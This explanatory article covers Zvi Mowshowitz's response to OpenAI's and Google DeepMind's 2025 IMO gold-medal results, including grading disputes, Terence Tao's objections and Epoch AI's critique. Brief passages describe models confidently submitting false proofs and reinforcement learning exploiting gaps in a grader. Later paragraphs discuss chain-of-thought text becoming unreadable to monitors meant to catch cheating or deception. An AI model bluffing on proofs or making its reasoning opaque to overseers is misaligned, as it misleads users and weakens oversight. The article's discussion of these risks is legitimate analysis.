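# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI mathematics and the 2025 IMO gold medal results

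## What happened at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and what did Mowshowitz write about it?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary school students that began in 1959. Its problems are hard and new each year, and AI companies now use them to test how well their systems reason. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model (a program that learns to write text by training on vast amounts of it) had reached a gold medal score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covered both results in a long post, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. He waited for DeepMind's announcement on Monday 21 July, and published before 28 July, when another company, Harmonic, was due to present its own result.

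The newsletter consists largely of roundups of AI news. When Patrick McKenzie called Mowshowitz a public intellectual in *Bet on it*, an episode of McKenzie's podcast, Mowshowitz added "rogue journalist about AI". He quotes researchers, company staff and critics, mostly from X, and answers each in a line or a few paragraphs. Much of any post is therefore in other people's words, including those of people he thinks are wrong. In the IMO post, he mentions that he once tried to make the American team and got as far as the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the national contest. He thinks he would probably have scored zero on the 2025 IMO. He also mentions playing the card game Magic: The Gathering competitively. He won a professional tournament in Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame, according to MTG Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz* page.

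### The contest

Each country sends up to six students. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each, and work alone with pen and paper. In 2025 the sessions took place on 15 and 16 July on the Sunshine Coast in Australia. The problems, called P1 to P6, come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

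Nearly all of those points are for proof. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a contestant who finds the right one without proving it gets at most one point out of seven, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Graders also give partial credit sparingly. On most of the mathematics exams that AI developers had relied on, by contrast, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so a lucky guess earns full marks.

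Medals depend on rank, and the 2025 thresholds were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. According to the IMO's *Results* table, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, or about 11%, compared with a usual share nearer 8%. The gold threshold had not been as high since 2005, which suggests that strong students could solve five of the problems but not the sixth. The marks in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) are consistent with this, since all three British gold medallists had full marks on P1 to P5 and zero on P6.

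### Two scores of 35

Both AI systems got the same marks as those three students. They solved P1 to P5 completely and scored zero on P6, for a total of 35, exactly the gold threshold. Mowshowitz placed the scores at the 92nd percentile, which would be right in a typical year. In 2025, 558 of 630 contestants scored below 35, so the 89th percentile is closer.

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July, in a post on X by its researcher Alexander Wei. Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that the result had surprised even many researchers inside the company, in a statement reproduced the same day by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. IMO coordinators therefore marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three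 former medallists mark its own.

The models worked under conditions close to the students'. Each model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English rather than computer code. Both companies kept to the contest's time limits. Willison noted after DeepMind's announcement that neither model had tools or internet access, so neither could run a calculation in a separate program or look up a similar problem.

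### What the companies disclosed

DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Gemini is Google's family of language models, and Deep Think is a mode that turns Gemini into a more computationally intensive reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length in text before it answers. The simplest reasoning models follow a single line of work, so they may use most of their allotted computation on a bad first idea. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a remedy called parallel thinking, in which the model pursues several possible solutions at once and combines them before it gives a final answer. For example, one line might try induction while another works through small cases. This takes more computation but little more time, which is useful in an exam with a four-and-a-half-hour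 limit. Mowshowitz described this as trading efficiency for speed.

The team also changed the training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to better scores. A few lines of code can score answers to the AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Researchers call this kind of automatic score a verifiable reward. A proof several pages long is harder to score because it has no such answer key. Luong and Lockhart write that they used new reinforcement learning techniques that could draw on more data from multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but they do not explain how they scored the attempts.

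DeepMind also gave Gemini two kinds of help specific to mathematics, access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints in its instructions on how to approach IMO problems. Mowshowitz did not think this counted for much against the result. The help sounded "mostly rather general" to him, and he pointed out that human contestants do far more preparation specific to the IMO.

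OpenAI published no technical paper, and its only disclosures were posts by its staff. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the scaling of test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A developer can increase test-time compute by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or by running more chains in parallel. Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and the IMO model for hours. He saw a lot of room to go further.

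Wei wrote that the team's training had gone beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards, and Brown wrote of new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. Neither explained how those techniques work, but Brown mentioned that the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data over the preceding months. Another colleague, Jerry Tworek, wrote that they had done very little work specific to the IMO.

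Wei also described the result in terms of time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A top human takes about a tenth of a minute to solve a problem from GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, and about one minute to solve one from MATH, a harder set at secondary school level. An AIME problem takes about 10 minutes, and an IMO problem takes about 100.

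Neither company disclosed how much computation it used or how many lines of reasoning it ran on each problem, and OpenAI did not confirm whether it ran several at once. Outsiders could not have repeated either experiment from what the companies released. Mowshowitz conceded late in his post that "we know essentially nothing about this new model" from OpenAI, and he made the same complaint about Google.

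### The 2024 system and the public models

DeepMind had come within a point of gold a year earlier, using a very different method. In July 2024, two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, when the gold threshold was 29. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that experts first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language. For AlphaProof this was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then searched through possible proof steps until it had a complete proof or disproof.

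Lean provided a verifiable reward, which natural language lacks. Every proof that passed Lean's check was used to strengthen the language model that suggested the steps. DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest, and continued it during the contest on AlphaProof's own variations of the contest problems. The geometry system solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, while other problems took up to three days.

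The 2025 systems did without the human translators, the automatic checker and the extra days, and they scored seven points more. But neither model solved the hardest problem of 2025, whereas AlphaProof had solved the hardest of 2024, which only five of 609 students managed. DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, as a side experiment under Thang Luong, who later led the 2025 effort. In 2024 it reported only that the results "showed great promise".

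The other comparison is with the models that anyone could use in July 2025. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested several of them on the IMO problems soon after the contest. MathArena is a project of ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT in Sofia that runs models on new competitions as they appear, before the problems can enter training data. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. The researchers repeated the procedure four times and averaged the scores. Two human judges marked every selected proof without knowing which model had written it. Since the IMO does not publish its marking scheme, the judges wrote their own in the same style.

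Here are the scores, with the two gold medal systems on top. GPT-5 is a later addition, because OpenAI released it only in August.

| System | Total (of 42) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0 |
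| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3.3 | 4 | 0 |
| o3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

No public model reached the 19 points needed for bronze, even though the tournament used to select their proofs had raised their scores. A judge who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without the tournament. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did badly partly because it often gave an answer with no explanation, which earns almost no points under IMO rules. It scored five points, or 11.9%, a figure Mowshowitz cited in response to Musk, who had called gold at the IMO "borderline trivial" for AI.

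Some of the gap between 13.3 and 35 may come from how much computation each system used and how its makers set it up, rather than from differences between the public models and the laboratories' private ones. Within days, outside researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also solve five of the problems if they led it through a longer series of steps. Mowshowitz passed on the claim but said he had no time to investigate how legitimate those solutions were.

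### Mowshowitz's reading

In the hours before OpenAI's post, sceptics took the low public scores as a sign of how weak the models still were. Mowshowitz collected their reactions under the heading "Skeptics Prematurely Declare Victory". Prediction markets had also rated a gold that year as unlikely. He thought people who were surprised by the result should revise their expectations about the future. In this field, that mostly means revising their timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching or exceeding people at most work.

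Mowshowitz wrote that getting gold was "surprising but not that big a deal", and granted that with P3 unusually easy the scores themselves were perhaps not terribly impressive. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) took that point much further in August, arguing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and that the sixth was far beyond anything it had done. But Mowshowitz called the way the companies had won "a really big deal". A year earlier, AI had needed specialised systems, a formal language and days of computation. Now general-purpose language models had written the proofs in prose, without tools, and he read this as a sign of large and unexpected gains to come in other kinds of reasoning.

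He seems to have expected closer inspection to calm him down, but he wrote that the longer he thought about the details, "the more freaked out I get rather than less". He added that nobody yet knew how far the methods would carry over to other work. He also made his judgement conditional on the companies "reporting accurately", which in OpenAI's case meant taking its word for most of the details.

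## Did OpenAI announce too early, and could the results be trusted?

The students received their medals at the closing ceremony on Saturday 19 July. Wei posted OpenAI's result at about 6pm Queensland time, or 1am in California, according to a statement by Brown that Willison reproduced. A volunteer who had helped mark the students' papers complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the medals. DeepMind announced its result on the morning of Monday 21 July, California time. Harmonic said it would wait until 3pm Pacific time on Monday 28 July because the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until then.

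### What the IMO had asked for

In 2025, the IMO worked officially with AI developers for the first time, according to Reuters' *Google, OpenAI bag gold to mark breakthrough in mathematics capabilities* (2025). Mikhail Samin, who comments on AI risk on X, reported that the cooperating companies met IMO representatives on 16 July, the day of the second exam, and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Reuters also gave the 28 July date.

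OpenAI had no part in that agreement. Brown said that about two months earlier the IMO had emailed the company about a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and he said nobody had approached it about a natural-language version. In a TechCrunch interview, republished by BusinessGhana as *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* (2025), he added that OpenAI did not know the IMO was running such a test with Google. Once OpenAI had its score, it spoke to an IMO board member. Brown said the board member asked it to wait until after the ceremony, and that nobody requested a later date.

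Samin's and Brown's accounts can both be true. Samin quoted someone involved who expected the IMO would have included OpenAI in the 16 July meeting if the company had got in touch beforehand. On that view, OpenAI did not know the ground rules because it had not asked. But the IMO knew how to reach OpenAI and, if Brown is right, wrote only about the Lean version.

Accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI posted before the ceremony. CCStartup's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reported that an IMO coordinator (one of the officials who mark the papers) had told Samin that it did, which would make Brown's account false. The coordinator also called OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate". The coordinator Joseph Myers used the same words that evening on a forum for Lean users, in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). Myers, however,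 wrote that OpenAI had announced before the closing party. The volunteer marker also put the announcement after the medals, so the evidence favours Brown on this point.

Myers was reporting a general feeling among the coordinators and the jury, which consists mainly of the national team leaders. The coordinators thought AI companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. He had discussed OpenAI's post at the party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General, who was happy for him to pass this on, but he stressed that he did not speak for the board. His message is good evidence that OpenAI had offended people at the contest, but it does not show that anyone had told the company to wait a week. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the early announcement "quite distasteful" in Asher's thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025) on the same forum. Two members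 of that thread proposed to stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies had reported.

Mowshowitz wrote that the cooperating companies had agreed to wait until "the following Monday, which was when Google announced", meaning 21 July, although his post quotes Samin and Harmonic giving 28 July. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Reuters that the competition had allowed cooperating companies to publish on 21 July, a week before the date it first set, which explains the difference. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also wrote that his company had respected the IMO Board's "original request" and had now received permission to publish. According to CCStartup, OpenAI's announcement prompted DeepMind to bring its own forward.

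Mowshowitz therefore seems to have confused the day DeepMind received permission with the day it had originally agreed to. His version understates how long the company was willing to wait. It had agreed to stay silent for nine days after the ceremony and ended up waiting two.

### Mowshowitz's verdict on OpenAI

Mowshowitz called OpenAI's announcement "a meaningful failure to properly honor the competition and process", though he did not think the company had broken any agreement or promise. Strictly speaking, he wrote, it owed nothing to the IMO or the students, and the publicity had presumably brought the students more attention overall. He also faulted OpenAI for not giving outsiders a proper opportunity to verify the result, and thought it should have known better. He was more understanding because a small team had made a last-minute effort, but wrote that it was "still not great".

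Because of this judgement, he held his own post until Google had announced, and he put Google's result first. He did this even though he thought OpenAI's result was probably the more meaningful achievement, given what the company claimed about its methods. He acknowledged that this impression might only reflect Google's poor marketing and its failure to share details.

His guess about attention is the weakest part of the verdict. The volunteer marker thought that press coverage of the models had drawn attention away from the students. Neither measured the coverage, but the marker also described a more direct problem. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company, which the post does not name, approached markers with laptops and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another coordinator described similar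 scenes at the closing party and presumed that the companies wanted to publish quickly.

### Who marked the proofs

Evan Chen, who coordinated P3, describes the usual marking process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators solve the problem and write a marking scheme before they see any student's work. They and the leader of each national team then read that team's papers separately and meet to agree on scores. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. The 2025 scheme for P3 was so strict that Chen several times had to ask the head of the P3 marking team to come and confirm it to a leader.

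According to Luong and Lockhart, IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students', and Dolinar publicly confirmed the score of 35. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its proofs independently and finalised the scores once all three agreed. Luong told TechCrunch that a claim to gold required marking under the IMO's own guidelines. He had a point, because OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold, and a stricter marker could have reduced it to silver by taking off a single point.

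Some of the contest's markers were also wary of the word "official". The volunteer marker wrote that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best" if a company had only consulted a couple of individual coordinators. The other coordinator pointed out that real coordination involves confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among markers, and that there were no formal rules for AI entries. Neither of them named DeepMind. Dolinar's confirmation gives DeepMind's score a backing that OpenAI's lacks, whatever procedure the coordinators followed.

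Mowshowitz mostly trusted OpenAI's score anyway, because the company had published its proofs. He thought someone would already have spotted anything in them that would have lost points. The proofs had been public for only a few days, though, and were hard to read. He called their language "garbled semi-English", and one user of the Lean forum worried that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. But the people who worked through them found little wrong. A commenter under the coordinator's post checked both companies' answers to P1, P4 and P5 and believed that every one contained a valid proof. The commenter thought they would most likely all earn full marks, although OpenAI's proof of P4 went in circles for a long time.

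The lack of an official marking scheme also matters less here than it would for most contestants, because such schemes are needed mainly to score partial solutions, and OpenAI claimed no partial credit.

### Tao's objections

A correct proof does not show how a company obtained it. In its closing-day statement, which a member posted in Jiang's thread, the IMO said that it "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computation the companies used, whether humans were involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. DeepMind's announcement ends by noting that the IMO had confirmed DeepMind's answers but had not reviewed its system or process.

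Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, explained why these conditions matter by imagining a team of six students whose leader changes the exam's format. The leader might give them several days for each problem, or put them in a machine where they experience months in four and a half hours. The students might work together, or the leader might submit only the best of their six solutions. If none was good enough, the team could quietly withdraw. The students would still have written every proof, but Tao thought a team that couldn't count on bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these.

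The table compares Tao's changes with what each company disclosed about its own run.

| Change of format | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| More time, or faster work in the same time | Official time limit, unknown computation | Official time limits, unknown computation |
| Problems rewritten in an easier form | No | No |
| Calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or internet | None | None |
| Several students working together | Yes, through parallel thinking | Yes, according to Brown |
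| Hints from the team leader | General hints and a collection of solutions | None disclosed |
| Submitting only the best of many attempts | Model combined its own lines of reasoning; any further selection undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Silent withdrawal after a bad result | Possible | Possible |

OpenAI had not said in its posts whether its model ran several lines of reasoning at once, but Brown told Reuters that it ran many. He called the computation "very expensive" and declined to give a figure. The time limits are also hard to compare. One reader in Jiang's other thread, *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), understood that OpenAI had used both four-and-a-half-hour sessions and DeepMind only one.

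Tao urged caution about simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the test conditions. He said he would not comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, and that he was not singling out any one result.

A made-up example shows how much repeated attempts can matter. Suppose a solver makes independent attempts at a problem, each with a 20% chance of proving it. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. With five such problems, the chance of producing a correct proof of all five rises from about 1 in 3,000 with one attempt each to about 57% with ten.

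But on average eight of the ten attempts at each problem are wrong, so a solver that chooses among them at random still has only a 20% chance of submitting a correct one. The extra attempts help only if someone can pick out a correct one. Myers had proposed a rule about this on 28 June, 17 days before the first exam. If a model makes many attempts, he wrote, the model itself should decide which to submit, and people should not choose the best of a hundred for it. Under that rule, recognising a good proof is part of the ability being tested. If a mathematician on the company's staff chooses instead, the score partly reflects that person's judgement.

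OpenAI did not say how it chose its final proofs. Wei wrote that on P6 the model "knew" it did not have a correct solution, which suggests that it could judge at least some of its own work. He gave few details of the set-up.

The procedure also made a large difference in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only 13.3 in the MathArena test. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had the same model check and revise its proofs, and they reported solutions to five problems. They checked these solutions themselves, and their early prompts included hints. According to a commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the hints included using induction on P1 and analytic geometry on P2. Still, changing the procedure took a public model from below bronze to roughly the gold threshold, which is consistent with Tao's argument.

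### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz wrote that if anyone was entitled to say "not so fast", it was Tao. He accepted the objections as valid but thought they missed the main point. He compared arguing over the conditions to "grading the horse's grammar" when the news was that the horse could talk. He thought that as long as the models had no outside tools or internet access, the conditions mattered mainly for comparing models, and only within a fairly narrow range of ability.

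He also defended parallel attempts. An AI system can run many copies of itself in the real world, so he saw no reason to forbid this in a test, any more than one would forbid a person from firing many neurons at once. He did not object to a separate category with limited computation, but did not think it important yet. In response to Tao's comparison, he wrote that 99.99% of high school students would still almost always score zero if they had nearly all the advantages Tao described, excluding only proof assistants, internet searches and hints strong enough to earn a point by themselves.

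Mowshowitz cared most about whether a language model could produce such proofs at all. A year earlier, no natural-language system had publicly done so at this level. If the companies described their runs honestly, their models could now do it within hours, regardless of how many attempts would be fairest.

His example of ordinary students works less well for computers. More attempts don't help a student who has no chance of finding a proof. But a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts about 63% of the time, and a company can afford 1,000 attempts. A checker would then have to find perhaps one good proof among the thousand. A high score could therefore come from a strong solver or from a weak solver with a very good checker, and these might perform quite differently on other problems.

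If parallel attempts are fair because the test should allow whatever AI can do in practice, it also matters whether a user could afford them. OpenAI disclosed only that its run was very expensive. Neither company reported how often its model would reach 35 points if the test were repeated.

Tao's objection also applies to Mowshowitz's own comparisons with people. He reported that the models had scored at the 92nd percentile, and he quoted an estimate that a gold medal marks one-in-a-million talent. These comparisons depend on the models and the students having taken much the same test. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, and that students would probably score higher too if they could pool their work in this way. Chen thought medal comparisons between people and computers were "more distracting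 than helpful", and advised mathematically minded readers to study the problems and solutions instead.

Mowshowitz overstated the evidence when he described the absence of tools and internet access as "confirmed". Only the companies had confirmed it, and the IMO had said that it could not even rule out human involvement.

### Could OpenAI have cheated?

Mowshowitz asked whether the results could be trusted, and noted that OpenAI had misled people about such things before. He had no proof either way but thought cheating was quite unlikely. In his view, different parts of OpenAI deserve different levels of trust, and this was not the kind of lie the company tends to tell. It also had little incentive to lie, because someone might expose the lie, and if the ability was not real the company would have nothing to show for it later. He had more doubt about whether the method was as general as OpenAI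 said.

His argument rests on OpenAI's character and incentives, but some outside evidence supports the same conclusion. DeepMind solved the same five problems, and IMO coordinators marked its answers. Epoch AI noted that Google had reported in May that Deep Think could solve a "medium-hard" problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI would therefore not have needed secret human help to score 35 points. None of this rules out smaller departures from the stated conditions, such as a person choosing between two finished proofs.

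The arrangements for the 2026 contest dealt with some of these doubts. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company that took part, described them in statements carried by InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. The rules prohibited human intervention, and the IMO's organisers marked the answers. Xiaohongshu's statements don't mention a limit on computation or a requirement to publish poor scores.

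## What did he think the results showed about AI reasoning?

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's result might matter well beyond mathematics because the company claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he wrote that this claim was the most impressive thing about the result. OpenAI had presented the techniques as a way to handle tasks whose results are hard to verify. A training method that doesn't depend on automatic marking could be useful for a lot of professional work, such as legal arguments and research plans, which no program can reliably mark.

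### Why proofs are hard to reward

Suppose the answer to an AIME problem is 204. A program can check millions of a model's attempts at almost no cost and reward the ones that reach 204. Some of those will have reached it through bad reasoning. But a random guess between 0 and 999 has only a one in a thousand chance of being right, so on average the reward favours models that reason well.

Proofs are harder to mark because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share no lines, and one false step can ruin an otherwise good argument. Someone has to check the whole proof, which Brown wrote takes experts hours. That is too slow for most of a model's training. A developer can use another language model as the judge, but then the judge's mistakes affect the training. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of gap, reinforcement learning will make the model more likely to write proofs with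 that gap.

Google's researchers encountered this difference when they built automatic graders from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports that their grader for short olympiad answers agreed with human graders in 791 of 800 cases. Their proof grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines for every problem, but the researchers still did not consider it a perfect substitute for experts and used human marks for their main results on proofs.

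Lean solves the marking problem, but only for work that people can express in a formal language. Sequoia Capital interviewed Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu for the podcast episode *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, in which Wei said that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world. He saw contest proofs as a small, difficult example of a broad set of tasks. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and some colleagues were sceptical until the method showed progress on hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI never explained the method, so outsiders had to look for clues in the model's output.

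### No answer to P6

One clue was that the model offered no solution to P6. Wei had said it "knew" it did not have a correct one, and described this kind of behaviour as an early sign that had excited the team about the research. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that the team had used a lot of computation on the problem, and the model had finished with "No answer".

Mowshowitz pointed out that a contestant who wants the highest score should always hand in something, because even a wrong solution can earn partial credit, though it rarely does. Training on short answers creates a similar incentive. If a wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, a model may learn to guess every time. Mathematicians had complained to Brown about this guessing in earlier reasoning models, which gave convincing but wrong answers. These took a long time to check, since the error might be a single reversed inequality.

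Gemini 2.5 Pro did something like this on P6. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but far fewer are enough. In their experiment, Huang and Yang instructed Gemini not to guess or hide gaps in its reasoning, but it still wrote a false proof that 4,048 was the minimum.

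In Brown's other example, a Stanford mathematician had been sending him the same hard problem each time a new reasoning model came out, and every model had answered it wrongly. The IMO model couldn't solve it either, but it recognised that it couldn't.

These are only two problems, and OpenAI published no figures on how often the model gave up on a problem it could have solved or submitted a false proof. Brown claimed only that it acknowledged its failures more often than earlier models. Epoch AI also found Wei's account plausible, for the less exciting reason that ordinary language models can already judge fairly well whether a contest proof is correct.

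### The broken English

The proofs that OpenAI did publish read like notes. One step in P3 uses the fact that an odd prime r cannot divide rⁿ − 1. A textbook explanation might be that r divides rⁿ and so cannot also divide the number just below it. OpenAI's model wrote that the difference was −1 and ended with "impossible. So cannot."

Mowshowitz thought this style made the proofs worse in some ways, but it also made him more inclined to believe that OpenAI was doing something different. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, also took the style as a sign that this was not a standard language model, but he thought it counted against the claim of generality. If the system differed so much from other language models, there was less reason to expect it to be as widely useful. Mowshowitz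 accepted that a model starting to lose its English might be losing its generality too, and he granted that one could consider Google's more natural proofs the more important result.

A commenter on his post thought people were making too much of the style. The commenter said that reinforcement learning produces this kind of text by default, and that developers have to train models separately to write readably. The commenter's example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek itself criticized the model's "poor readability" in its paper.

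OpenAI's explanation fits this better than Mowshowitz's. Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and said the small team had not put much effort into readability, though it knew how to. Brown said they had considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but published the originals for transparency. The style is therefore weak evidence of a new method.

Mowshowitz also thought the broken English should worry anyone who hopes to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Researchers read this text partly to catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive its users. Rewarding a model only for results does nothing to keep the text readable. If broken English is a normal product of reinforcement learning, as the reader argued, this worry applies to many more models than OpenAI's. Rewriting the finished proof in good English doesn't help, because a monitor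 needs to understand the reasoning that came before it.

The IMO model's reasoning was still partly readable. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he could tell roughly how the work was going. The model wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it was not.

### How far he believed OpenAI

Mowshowitz wrote that he was "mostly inclined to believe" OpenAI on the main thrust of what had happened. He gave the company credit for having something that it believed came from a general approach and that it expected to generalise. He wrote that the result might not be a big deal and might not transfer well to other contexts, but "it doesn't feel fake".

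He had less patience with people who explained the result away. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Mowshowitz described a "grand tradition" of using it to explain why AI can do one set of tasks but not another. When a company announces that AI can now do a task from the second set, he said, people move that task to the first, say that someone had merely misclassified it, and repeat the explanation for the remaining tasks.

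This is a good objection to critics who call tasks easy only after AI has done them, but it is weaker against critics who can show independently that the tasks were easy.

### Burnham's case that the contest showed little

Greg Burnham, who wrote both of Epoch AI's articles on the contest, tried to show this in August 2025. He used Evan Chen's MOHS ratings, which measure how hard olympiad problems are for people.

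| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | Burnham's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight solves it, but the models needed a lot of algebra |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with several cases |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard, and needs creativity and abstraction |

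Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five problems the new models solved were all easier than these, while P6 was much harder. A problem or two rated between 30 and 45 could have shown whether the models had gained a new ability, but this contest had none between 25 and 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had included five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated as high as P6.

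Burnham also read the solutions for signs of creativity and found none. The most interesting example was P1, which involves a triangular array of dots, with n dots along each side, and n lines that together cover every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the problem asks how many of the lines can be sunny.

The outline of the triangle contains 3n − 3 dots. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the outline in at most two dots, so n such lines can cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind and doesn't change the number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, where a short check shows that the number of sunny lines can be zero, one or three.

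A person can see from a sketch that removing a side leaves a smaller copy of the triangle, but both models proved it with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guessed that they lacked spatial intuition and had needed more thinking time to find another method.

Burnham's own forecast slightly weakens his case. In Epoch AI's article before the contest, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve P3 or P6. Both models then solved P3. He responded that P3 had been unusually easy, which sounds like the habit Mowshowitz complained about. But more than 15% of the contestants had solved it, the highest share for any P3 in ten years, and Burnham had warned in advance that a medal would mean little without a close look at the problems.

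He did think the models' reliability was an achievement. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. He considered this relevant to any field where people can recognise good work but a program can't check it, at least when the reasoning isn't too hard. Mowshowitz found something similar important, and they mainly disagreed about how much to infer from it.

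Mowshowitz had quoted Burnham's first reaction on X, in which Burnham made most of this argument and also said he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have replied to the longer article.

### What public models could do

Huang and Yang's work, which Mowshowitz had not checked, gives Burnham's argument more support. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) for thinking per request, and it almost always ran out on IMO problems, so Huang and Yang divided the work into several requests. The model wrote a solution and improved it. Then, under different instructions, it acted as a strict examiner and listed every error and gap. It revised the solution and repeated the cycle. The procedure accepted a solution only if it passed the examiner's check five times.

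They later removed their hints for P1 and P2 and still got solutions, though this took more computation. By October 2025 they reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 could each solve P1 to P5 this way, but all three failed on P6. GPT-5 was the only one released after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems.

MathArena tested the procedure independently on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself and 94.5% with the procedure, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants. Public models apparently already had much of the ability needed for contests like these.

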